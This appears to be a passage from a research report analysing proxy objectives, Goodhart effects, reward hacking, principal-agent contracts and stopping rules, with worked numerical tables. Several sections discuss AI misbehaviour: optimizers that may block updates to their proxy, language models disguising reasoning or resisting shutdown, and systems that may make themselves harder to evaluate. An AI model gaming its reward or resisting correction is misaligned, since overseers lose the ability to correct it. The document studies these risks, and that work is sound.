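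After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and changes λ in proportion to the loss minus a target rate. With a target of 5%, a full loss of 1 raises λ by 19 times as much as a harmless action lowers it, so λ holds steady on average when one action in 20 causes a full loss. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss is at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that enough caution eventually eliminates harmful actions. In their tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent with adversarial aims, and violations in a set of text games fell substantially while the agent kept its reward. Violation rates were close to the targets in both settings.

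This is progress beyond grid worlds, but it weakens the guarantee in two ways that matter for the 2020 theorem. Somebody has to observe the losses, so harm to an attribute that nobody monitors never raises λ. Each loss is also capped at 1, so the method controls the average capped loss, not the size of the worst loss. An omitted attribute that collapses once may count as a single loss, however severe the collapse.

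### Interaction with an unrestricted optimizer

In their other remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the human sees every state so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimizer off. Between interventions, the optimizer increases the current proxy in any feasible way.

By Proposition 3, the best gain the human can guarantee under these rules is zero, by switching the optimizer off at once. For example, an optimizer could raise a measured attribute by 0.01 units a day while lowering an omitted one by 100. The proxy would rise, so the optimizer would break no rule, but utility would fall from the start. However often the human checks, there is some path the optimizer could take that lowers utility before the next check.

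The proof doesn't mention the floors, and high floors can make the proposition false, though this exception is the report's own. In the happiness-and-beauty example with floors at zero, a person who starts at (2, 2) can choose x as the proxy, wait, and end up about 0.25 better off whatever route the optimizer takes. If both floors are instead at −1, the optimizer can drop the omitted attribute to −1 before the first check. Utility then can't return to 4 under that proxy, and switching to the other proxy lets the optimizer do the same thing again.

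### An efficient optimizer and the most sensitive attributes

The optimizer in Proposition 3 destroys beauty without gaining anything from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimizer is *efficient*, meaning that it never moves to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy, changes no attribute by more and changes at least one by less. An efficient recommender may still cut diversity, but only to gain revenue or engagement.

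An efficient optimizer still ends with y at its floor if x is the permanent proxy, so the human must also choose the proxy well. By Theorem 3, the human should measure the attributes with the highest sensitivities, meaning those where the next unit of budget adds the most utility. If every measured attribute is strictly more sensitive than every omitted one, any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as it stays close enough to the starting state.

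This is because an efficient optimizer takes budget from omitted attributes only to increase measured ones, where it adds more utility. In the published proof, this gain is proportional to the size of the move, while the error from ignoring the curvature of U and C is proportional to its square, so the gain is larger when the move is small enough. The proof tacitly assumes that all the measured attributes rise. If one falls while another rises, the result still holds, because an efficient optimizer makes that swap only when it moves budget to the more sensitive attribute.

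The next table (calculated for this report) follows an efficient optimizer that starts at (2, 4) with x as the proxy.

| x | y | Sensitivity of x | Sensitivity of y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.44 | 4.25 |

Utility rises exactly as long as x is the more sensitive attribute. The same is true whenever U and C are both sums with one term for each attribute (this extension is the report's own). As budget moves, the attributes that receive it become less sensitive and those that lose it become more sensitive. The last unit moved therefore adds the least utility, so if it still raises utility, every earlier unit did too.

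Under Proposition 4, the human can repeat the procedure at every check, choosing new attributes each time, if the optimizer moves too slowly to leave the safe neighborhood before the next check. From (2, 4), utility stays above 6 until the optimizer reaches (4, 2), which is 2.83 units away in a straight line. If the state moves by at most 0.5 units a day, checking every five days prevents any net loss from this start. With monthly checks, the optimizer might reach (4.25, 0) before the human intervenes. The safe distance also shrinks to zero as the sensitivities approach each other, so with a fixed interval the guarantee stops holding a little before the best state.

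If the proxy can include only k attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee improvement only until the k + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied. Take three attributes with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 20, true utility x + y + z, and a start at (4, 1, 1). Utility starts at 6 and could reach 8.21. But y and z are already tied as the most sensitive attributes, so a human who can measure only one attribute at a time has no guarantee of any improvement. If the proxy is y, the optimizer may take the resources from z instead of x, and raising y from 1 to 1.58 by lowering z from 1 to 0 reduces utility to 5.58.

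### Freezing and updating together

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's last result combines the two remedies. At each check, the human puts the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute into the proxy and freezes all the others. By Proposition 5, this procedure converges to a state with the highest feasible utility.

The three-attribute example shows how this works. The table (calculated for this report) assumes that the optimizer finishes optimizing each proxy before the human changes it. Where two attributes are tied, either can be used.

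| Proxy | Frozen | x | y | z | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| x + y | z | 3.17 | 3.17 | 1 | 7.34 |
| x + z | y | 2.46 | 3.17 | 2.46 | 8.09 |
| x + y | z | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.46 | 8.18 |
| x + z | y | 2.67 | 2.86 | 2.67 | 8.20 |

At the start, x uses 16 of the 20 units of budget, and y and z use 2 each. In the first round, z keeps its 2 units, and the optimizer splits the other 18 equally between x and y. Each later round splits another pair's combined budget equally. Utility approaches 8.21, its value when all three attributes equal 2.74.

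Utility can't fall in any round, because the frozen attributes make every proxy gain a true gain. It also can't rise forever, so it approaches some limit. At that limit the budget must be used up and all sensitivities must be equal, or one more round would bring a further gain. Because U is concave and C convex, no other feasible state is better than one with these properties. (The published proof swaps the slopes of U and C in two lines, but the argument works once they are put right.)

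Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result needs the assumptions behind both remedies, but the proof uses neither efficiency nor the speed limit. Once the other attributes are frozen, a late check does no harm and may even help, since an optimizer that had time for less and less progress in each round could stall before reaching the best state.

Floors cause more trouble, because the least sensitive attribute may already be at its floor. Suppose that the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 32 × 2ᶻ ≤ 52, all floors are zero, and the start is (4, 2, 0). Here z is the least sensitive attribute and y the most sensitive, so the rule freezes x. But z has nothing left to give up, and utility stays at 6 although moving budget from x to y would raise it to 6.64. The rule works again if the human picks the least sensitive attribute from among those above their floors. (The example and the repair are the report's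 own.)

According to the reviewer who raised the growing tree, the submitted paper claimed to identify a scenario where interaction is *necessary*, but its results showed only that interaction is sufficient. The abstract of the published paper says "desirable" instead. The reviewer was right, since freezing alone prevents a loss. In the three-attribute example, interaction is necessary only for reaching the optimum, which requires all three attributes to change. A proxy that covers two of them while the third is frozen can reach a utility of at most 7.34. If z is left free instead, a permanent proxy of x + y ends at a utility of 6.50 when the floor of z is 0 and −3.36 when it is −10.

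### How much the human has to know

The same reviewer's more damaging objection was that the human must know U to find the most sensitive attributes, and anyone who knows U can simply use it as the objective. The human must also know C, which seems hard to find out in a complex environment. The reviewer thought objectives are hard to specify largely because people don't know which attributes matter most to them.

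Neth makes a similar point about measurement. Any attribute may need to enter the proxy at some stage, so the human must be able to measure all of them. But people use proxies because they can't do that, and if they could, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy.

The procedure can work with somewhat less knowledge than this suggests. The human in the three-attribute example could ignore sensitivities and work through the pairs in a fixed order: x and y, then x and z, then y and z, and so on. In this variant, which is the report's own, utility would go through the same values as before (7.34, 8.09, 8.18 and 8.20). The human then has to compare only two attributes at a time, near the current state, with everything else unchanged. People can often make such a comparison even when they couldn't write down U. The drawback is that it takes more rounds, especially when there are many attributes.

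Even so, this variant needs a complete list of attributes and a way to observe each one. If a person can compare every pair everywhere, those comparisons largely determine U. The objection therefore stands against Proposition 5 as a practical method, but it is weaker against freezing alone, which doesn't require anyone to value the omitted attributes.

Neth also objects that the result relies on compactness, which rules out utility functions with a lower bound. This seems less serious. If true utility is the sigmoid of x + y + z, the sensitivities keep the same order, and each round leads to the same state as in the table. The procedure thus works for any bounded utility that ranks states as a suitable unbounded one does. (This reply is the report's own.)

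Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent the damage. He adds that one can keep several proxies and make sure to do well on all of them, though together they may still miss something that matters.

### Updating a proxy without knowing true utility

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, offer a partial answer to the objection about knowledge. Their method requires a person to compare outcomes but not to say which attributes are sensitive. It starts from a reward function that somebody has written by hand and repairs it in rounds:

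1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Ask a person to compare what this policy does with what a reference policy does, such as a simple rule or a policy already in use.
3. Learn a correction from all the comparisons so far, add it to the original reward function and repeat.

When the original function ranks a pair of behaviors wrongly, the correction could raise the reward for the better one or lower the reward for the worse one. The method favors lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high for some behaviors. It also avoids changing rewards where the original function already ranks behaviors as the person does. On a standard set of reward-hacking problems, it matched or beat the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

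In the terms of the 2020 model, the corrections can add an omitted attribute to the proxy if the person notices it when comparing outcomes and the system's description of the world records it. The experiments don't test whether people notice, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the preferences from a statistical model. Their theoretical guarantee covers only small, discrete problems in which the true return is a weighted sum of known features. The method also trains a policy on a flawed proxy before anyone corrects the proxy. That is acceptable in a simulator, but in the 2020 model the optimizer acts directly on the world.

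Repairing a proxy one fault at a time has a further danger, which appears in the 2020 model when only some omitted attributes are frozen. In the three-attribute example, suppose the proxy is x, and y and z can each fall as low as −100. The table (calculated for this report) shows where the optimizer ends up when it starts from (4, 1, 1).

| Frozen | Final true utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −195.68 |
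| y | −94.83 |
| y and z | 6 |

Freezing y prevents the optimizer from reducing it, but the optimizer still reduces z to its minimum, and the loss still grows without bound as that minimum is lowered.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar pattern in a language model. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, often give long answers higher scores. The researchers trained a small model with no length penalty and with two strengths of penalty, four times each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. The mechanism differs from the one in the 2020 model because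 length and confidence are correlated features of an answer and don't draw on a shared budget.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the fault elsewhere, even if the true reward of every test answer is known. Evaluators have to examine the answers the model gives after training on the repaired proxy, and track features besides the one they repaired. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repair methods, and for none of them was enough evidence reported to rule out that the fault had moved elsewhere. The human in the 2020 model avoids this problem only because they are assumed to see every attribute of every state along the path.

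### Whether the optimizer accepts a new proxy

In the 2020 model, a new proxy or an order to switch off always takes effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that preserving the human's ability to make these changes is key to their interactive solution. But an optimizer that plans ahead may have a reason to interfere with that ability. If the current proxy is x + y and the optimizer foresees that the human will replace it with x + z, it can keep x + y higher by preventing the change.

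Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to remove this incentive from almost any goal. The designer first lets the agent refuse a change of goal without penalty, so it gains nothing by sacrificing reward to prevent one. The designer then replaces the original goal with one that rewards each action with the value it would have had if the agent had refused the change, whether or not the agent refuses. A small bonus for accepting the change makes the agent prefer to accept. The agent also considers only its immediate reward, though that reward is based on a prediction that extends further into the future.

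An agent with such a goal would pursue x + y as though that proxy were permanent and still accept x + z when the human sends it, as the 2020 optimizer does by assumption. Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance before a change arrives, provided that the agent's actions have the same effects whichever goal it holds. The transformation worked in grid worlds, and instructions based on it greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid being shut down. The agent might still block a change if it can do so without lowering its utility, because the proof doesn't rule this out. Hudson therefore advises building the update channel so that disrupting it always lowers the agent's utility.

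## Deciding how strongly to reward the measured part

If nobody can complete, freeze or replace the proxy, the designer may still be able to choose how much depends on it. Economists studied this choice long before 2020, for employers who can measure only part of an employee's work. The standard model is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One example is a teacher whose students take standardized tests in basic skills. Paying for test scores may make the teacher work harder, but it also draws effort away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover. The model can be used to work out how much of the teacher's pay should depend on the scores, which is sometimes none of it.

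### The model

An agent (the teacher) works for a principal (the school) and chooses effort levels t₁ and t₂ for two tasks. Effort has a private cost to the agent, and each further unit costs more than the last. The principal benefits from the effort but can't see it. For each task, the principal sees at most a signal equal to the effort plus normally distributed noise. The principal pays the agent a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of the signal.

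The agent dislikes risk, and noise makes the pay risky. If r measures the agent's aversion to risk and v is the variance of the noise, the risk is as bad for the agent as losing ½rvα² of pay for certain. The fixed wage only divides the gains between the two parties, so the best rate is the one that maximizes their joint surplus:

benefit to the principal − private cost − ½rvα².

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved in 1987 that pay that rises linearly with measured results is optimal if the agent works continuously and can see the results accumulate. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), Holmstrom explains why a bonus for reaching a monthly target does worse. A salesperson who has already reached the target, or can no longer reach it, will move sales into the next month.

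### The best rate when one task cannot be measured

Suppose only the first task has a signal. Let b₁ and b₂ be the benefits of one more unit of effort on each task, and c₁ and c₂ the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on it. The cross term m is how much a unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for the agent's time and negative if work on one makes the other easier.

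1. The agent works on the first task until another unit would cost as much as it pays, α. Nobody pays for the second task, so the agent works on it only until another unit would start to be unpleasant, where its marginal cost is zero.
2. If the principal raises α, the agent increases t₁. Each extra unit raises the marginal cost of the second task by m, so the agent cuts t₂ by m/c₂ to bring that cost back to zero.
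3. The cut makes the first task a little easier. Its marginal cost therefore rises by only c₁ − m²/c₂ per unit, and α has to rise by this amount to produce one more unit of t₁.
4. That extra unit adds b₁ to the benefit and α to the private cost. The cut in t₂ loses b₂m/c₂ of benefit and saves the agent nothing at the margin. The cost of risk rises by rvα(c₁ − m²/c₂). At the best rate, these gains and losses cancel out.

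Solving for α gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

α = (b₁ − b₂m/c₂) / (1 + rv(c₁ − m²/c₂)).

The numerator is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator grows with the agent's aversion to risk, the noise, and the increase in pay needed to get another unit of effort. If the tasks don't interact, m is zero and the formula reduces to b₁/(1 + rvc₁), the rule for a single task.

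The table (calculated for this report) sets b₁, c₁ and c₂ to 1. In the first two columns of rates, rv is also 1.

| Cross term m | Best rate, b₂ = 1 | Best rate, b₂ = 2 | Best rate, b₂ = 1 and no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | −0.44 | 0.20 |

With equal benefits, competition for effort lowers the best rate from 0.5 to about 0.15. Measuring the first task perfectly raises it only to 0.2, because rewarding that task still draws effort away from the second. If work on each task helps with the other, the principal should reward the measured one more strongly than if it were the only task.

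The formula finds the best rate only among those at which the agent still does some of both tasks, so it needs a further check. Suppose the private cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + 0.8t₁t₂ − a(t₁ + t₂), where a higher a means that the agent enjoys the work more. If a is 2, the joint surplus is 4.49 at the formula's rate of 0.147 and 4.25 at a rate of 0.5, where the agent abandons the second task. If a is 1, the surplus is 1.71 at the formula's rate and 1.75 at 0.5. In that case it is better to give up on the unmeasured task and pay well for the measured one. (This example is the report's own.)

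### When the best rate is zero or negative

The best rate is zero when b₁ equals b₂m/c₂, as it does in the example if m is 0.8 and b₂ is 1.25. If the unmeasured task is worth more, the best rate is negative, and the agent loses pay for doing well at something the principal values. But an agent who can lower the measured result at no cost would respond to a negative rate by doing so, so the principal does best with a rate of zero, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

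A zero rate can also be best when the agent finds all work equally tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a contractor remodeling a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without any attention to detail. Any positive rate for punctuality draws all the contractor's effort to punctuality. With a fixed wage, the contractor will still do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the owner can decide. This result holds even without risk aversion, but only if the contractor is willing to do some work without extra pay.

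Some evidence fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronics firms, in which difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted that a firm would employ its own sales force instead of independent representatives. In fast-food chains, franchisees kept at least 90% of each additional dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically received no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so strong rewards for current sales are less likely to make them neglect it. These are correlations, and other differences between the two kinds of firm may contribute.

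The principal can also change how tasks are divided between workers. In a version of the model with two workers, it is best to give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other worker the rest. The principal can then give the first worker strong incentives, because that worker has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. This requires tasks that can be separated, and speed and care in the same piece of work usually can't be assigned to different people.

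A measure may also count something worthless. In a variant that Holmstrom credits to George Baker, the agent can raise the measured result either by real work, which the principal values, or by manipulation, which nobody values. Suppose each activity has a private cost to the agent of half the square of its amount, and there is no noise. At a reward rate of α, the agent does α units of both, and the joint surplus is α − α² (by this report's calculation). The surplus is highest at a rate of 0.5, falls to zero at 1, and is −2 at 2. Holmstrom's real-world example is Wells Fargo, where managers under tightening sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties.

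### Which difference prevents the unlimited loss

Pay for the measured task corresponds to a subset proxy, and the unmeasured task corresponds to an omitted attribute. Otherwise, the setting differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in several respects.

| | Holmstrom and Milgrom | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own costs | Rise with effort | None |
| Where the agent stops | Where another unit costs more than it pays | At the highest feasible value of the proxy |
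| What the principal chooses | What to reward and how strongly | What to reward |
| Shared resource | Effort, which can grow with pay | A fixed budget |
| Loss | Finite | Unlimited as an omitted attribute's floor drops, if compactness holds |

The agent's own costs prevent the unlimited loss. Without them, choosing the strength of the reward would not help. Multiplying a proxy by 0.1 doesn't change which states maximize it, so the optimizer would end up in the same place. Only a multiplier of zero would make a difference, because it would effectively switch the optimizer off.

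The earlier example, extended for this report, shows how the costs work. Let b₂ = 2, m = 0.8 and a = 2, and allow t₂ to be negative, which could represent wearing out shared machines. The table gives the principal's benefit, t₁ + 2t₂, which is 3.33 with a fixed wage.

| Floor of t₂ | Rate 1 | Rate 10 | Rate 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 12.0 | 102 |
| −10 | 1.67 | 0 | 90 |
| −100 | 1.67 | −13.3 | −18 |
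| −1,000 | 1.67 | −13.3 | −163 |

At any fixed rate, lowering the floor eventually makes no difference, because pushing t₂ any lower costs the agent too much. But if the floor is low enough, raising the rate can make the loss as large as one likes. The principal's control over the rate is therefore valuable only because the agent has costs to weigh against the reward.

Human employees have such costs, but a designer usually has to add them for an AI system. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) models the reward as a contract and the AI system as an agent whose objective includes an entropy term that limits its response. The strength of the reward relative to that term corresponds to the pay rate, and choosing it is one way to limit optimization.

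The finite losses in economic models are weak evidence that AI systems will do only limited harm. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the principal-agent literature counts against the extreme losses in some AI scenarios. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an Alignment Forum post, replies that most of these models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out unforeseen harmful actions. Very few of the models have an agent more capable than the principal, and changing their assumptions often changes their conclusions.

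The pay-rate formula has the same limitation, because the principal must know how much the unmeasured task is worth and how strongly it competes with the measured one. A designer who doesn't know what the proxy omits can't estimate either. But a designer who only suspects that something valuable competes with the measured part still has a reason to choose a lower rate than the single-task rule gives.

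### From incomplete contracts to reward functions

The idea of an incomplete contract links the two literatures. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because nobody foresees every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some things. Sometimes the parties leave gaps deliberately and expect to renegotiate.

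*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argued that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook side effects, limit engineering work, can't implement some rewards with known methods, or plan to revise the reward later. The paper concludes that designers should expect misspecified rewards and design for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) cite it to explain why their robot's objective covers only some of the attributes.

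Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply the multi-task model to a self-driving car. Rewarding the car for arriving quickly is easy, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is hard, so they suggest rewarding speed less than one could. This makes sense if the reward also includes some measure of cooperation, even an unreliable one, because a weaker reward for speed gives that measure more relative weight. If the reward doesn't include cooperation at all, halving the reward for speed won't change the behavior of a car that fully maximizes it and has nothing to weigh against it.

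Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out another difference between human and artificial agents. A worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes will still walk around a vase in the way, because breaking it could lead to dismissal, criticism or guilt. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, these consequences add to the private cost of working carelessly. A robot whose reward function copies that contract faces none of them. They therefore suggest building systems that can consult human norms to fill the gaps. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* fairly describes their work as mostly conceptual.

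### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026) formalize the analogy in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. The quality of an AI system's output has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system divides a fixed amount of effort, such as computation, among the dimensions, with diminishing returns on each.

The system behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight. These weights depend on λ, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's actual goals, drives the system's behavior. The weight of a measured dimension is λ times its weight in the evaluation plus (1 − λ) times its true weight to the principal. An unmeasured dimension gets only the second term. If λ were 1, unmeasured dimensions would get no effort, as in the first theorem of the 2020 paper.

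Their main results are the following:

- **Proposition 1.** Unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than in the best allocation, and usually get less. The principal ends up worse off than under that allocation.
- **Distortion index.** Dividing a dimension's weight in the system's behavior by its true weight shows in advance where the system will do too much or too little. Developers can estimate this because they can inspect a reward model, whereas an employer can't inspect an employee's motives in the same way.
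- **Proposition 2.** Every pair of tools may interact, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers tends to zero, and the distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed share of unmeasured dimensions.

Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Proposition 1 supports this in most cases, but the claim that the principal always loses holds only if the best allocation includes some effort on an unmeasured dimension. If it is best to spend the whole budget on one measured dimension, the system may do exactly that, and the principal loses nothing. Neth's Minimal Balance condition rules out the same exception in the 2020 model.

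The index is useful for comparison, but its cutoff is wrong. Wang and Huang state that, when every dimension responds to effort in the same way, a measured dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. Suppose that there are three equally important dimensions, quality grows with the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5. The evaluation gives weights of 1.2 and 5 to two dimensions and omits the third. The first has an index of 1.1, yet it gets about 12% of the effort when the best share is 33%, because the second takes 86%. (This counterexample and the next calculation are the report's own.)

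A more serious problem with Proposition 2 is that its last step assumes distortion always increases with the share of unmeasured dimensions, which Proposition 1 doesn't prove. The table gives the principal's loss, as a percentage of the best possible value, when all dimensions are equally important, quality again grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation gives each measured dimension its true weight.

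| Share of dimensions unmeasured | Loss, λ = 0.5 | Loss, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 22.6% |
| 90% | 3.5% | 42.5% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 22.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 3.8% |

The loss eventually shrinks, because few measured dimensions are left to draw effort away from the rest. It might not shrink if the evaluation gave those few ever larger weights, or if λ were 1. Adding tools may well make reward hacking worse, but that doesn't follow from the model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, nevertheless multiplies its distortion score by a heuristic factor that depends only on the number of tools. With ten tools, the factor raises any score above about 0.15 to the maximum.

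Wang and Huang want axioms that no alignment researcher would deny, but some of their modeling choices are contestable. They count an evaluator that outputs a single score as covering only one dimension, even if that score reflects many. By that reasoning, the principal's own utility function would also cover only one dimension, although maximizing it gives the best possible result. Coverage should depend on which dimensions affect the score.

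A shortage of effort also probably doesn't explain all the behavior Wang and Huang discuss. For a chatbot, flattering a user doesn't obviously take less computation than disagreeing. And the same effort may improve several dimensions at once, which they acknowledge would reduce the distortion.

They report no experiments, but propose giving the same model more tools and measuring whether quality falls on the dimensions nobody evaluates. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable system would start spending effort to make itself harder to evaluate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes more modestly from this kind of work that an AI system can, without malicious intent, neglect what its evaluation omits.

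## Deciding when to stop optimizing

A designer who has to keep a flawed proxy can also stop the optimizer before the proxy reaches its highest value. The main theorem is little help in deciding when to stop, because it describes where optimization ends and assumes too little about the path there to determine when true utility starts to fall.

### Two routes to the same end

In the happiness-and-beauty example, happiness (x) and beauty (y) have floors at zero and share a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. Suppose two optimizers start at x = 3 and y = 3. The first spends the unused budget on happiness before it cuts any beauty. The second removes all the beauty almost immediately and then raises happiness. The table, calculated for this report, compares them at equal values of the proxy.

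| x (the proxy) | y, first route | True utility, first route | y, second route | True utility, second route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.3 | 3 | 6.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 0 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 0 | 4.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Both routes meet the model's requirements, and someone who saw only the proxy could not tell them apart. On the first, true utility rises until x reaches 3.58 and then falls. On the second, it falls at once and later partly recovers. An efficient optimizer would not take the second route, which gives up beauty for no gain. But even an efficient optimizer can lower true utility from the first step, as it does when it starts from x = 4 and y = 2, where y is the more sensitive attribute.

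The model doesn't specify how long optimization takes, so an optimizer could pass through the same states in a day or a century. Neth quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, and replies that it would be foolish to hope to die before the proxies fail.

The proof does limit how far the proxy can rise before utility falls below a given level, though not how long this takes. (This observation is the report's own.) Among the states that satisfy the budget and have a utility of at least 6, the highest x is 4, so on every route utility is below 6 once x exceeds 4. It is below 5 once x exceeds 4.19. Finding these limits requires knowing U and C. No limit on x guarantees that utility won't fall, as the second route shows.

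### Stopping when things get worse

The simplest stopping rule is what Neth calls "chill optimization". The designer builds the best available proxy, runs the optimizer on it, stops when true utility starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. The designer only needs to know whether things are getting better or worse overall, and doesn't have to measure true utility or any attribute's sensitivity.

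On the first route in the table, this rule stops the optimizer at a utility of about 6.58, close to the highest feasible value of 6.64. On the second route, it stops the optimizer almost immediately, at a utility just below 6. As Neth says, the rule doesn't guarantee the best state, or even any gain, but it prevents a long decline.

Neth mainly worries that people often can't tell whether true utility is rising or falling, especially if the effects take time to appear. To use this report's own figures, suppose that on the first route, once the idle budget has run out, the optimizer cuts beauty by 0.5 each month. Utility drops from 6.58 to 6.34 in the first month. A person who sees this at once loses little, but one who learns each month's result three months late stops the optimizer in the fourth month, when utility is 5.17, lower than at the start.

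Other causes of change can also hide the decline. In this example, the optimizer never lowers utility by more than 0.47 in a month, so if something unrelated adds 0.5 every month, the person sees utility rise steadily until beauty is gone. The person may also blame a helpful optimizer for a loss caused by a natural disaster or a hostile party. Such events can also push the world into states where a previously reliable proxy fails.

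A comparison group solves part of this problem. A platform could leave some randomly chosen users on the old ranking and compare them with the rest, which would separate the effect of the ranking from outside events. It wouldn't shorten the delay, and it would work badly for something like community well-being, which both groups share. (This suggestion is the report's own.)

Somebody must also be able to stop the optimizer. Neth finds the rule plausible for public policy, although legal or institutional reasons may keep a failing policy in place. For AI systems, the rule works only if they let people switch them off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks securing the off-switch is arguably easier than constructing the best proxy for every state.

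### Stopping by a bound on the proxy's error

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a geometric picture of reinforcement learning to derive a stopping rule that doesn't require observing true utility. The designer does need a limit on how much the proxy can differ from the true reward.

As in Skalse and colleagues' proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. The true and proxy rewards each rise fastest in some direction, and the angle between those two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies identically.

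1. An optimizer that starts inside the solid and always raises the proxy as fast as possible moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises too.
2. When the optimizer reaches a face, it can't continue straight on, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. True reward may now fall. This can happen only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the line perpendicular to the face.
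3. Each new face turns the path again, and the proxy never gains more per unit of distance than it did before the turn. The perpendicular gets closer to the proxy's direction, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely the further the optimizer goes.

Suppose the designer knows that the angle is at most θ. The optimizer should continue as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance is at least sin θ times its gain inside the solid. With a limit of 30 degrees, for example, it should stop when the gain drops below half of the original rate. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this threshold is exact. While the gain is above it, no true reward within the limit can fall. Below it, at least one would. If the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the stopping point also gives the best worst-case result on that path. (The paper's pseudocode prints the comparison the wrong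 way round, so anyone who implements the rule should follow its Corollary 1.)

The rule also works in the happiness-and-beauty example, where the budget encloses a convex region and both functions are linear. The angle between the directions of x + y and x is 45 degrees. The table, calculated for this report, shows where the rule stops optimization for different assumed angles, starting from x = 2 and y = 4.

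| Assumed limit on the angle | Final x | Final y | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 60° | 2.87 | 3.66 | 6.54 |
| 45° (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 30° | 3.66 | 2.87 | 6.54 |
| 10° | 4.09 | 1.58 | 5.67 |
| No stopping | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

With the correct angle, the optimizer stops at the best state, even though its proxy still omits beauty. If the floor of beauty were −100 instead of 0, only the last row would change, to −95.68. In this example the rule turns an unlimited loss into a limited one, but it requires a limit on how much the omitted attribute matters. If true utility is x + wy, the tangent of the angle is w, so a designer who can't put a limit on w has to assume an angle of up to 90 degrees, and then the optimizer may not leave the starting state.

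### What early stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and built a series of proxies that moved gradually from it towards the other. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy more strongly, but it never fell when they used the stopping rule.

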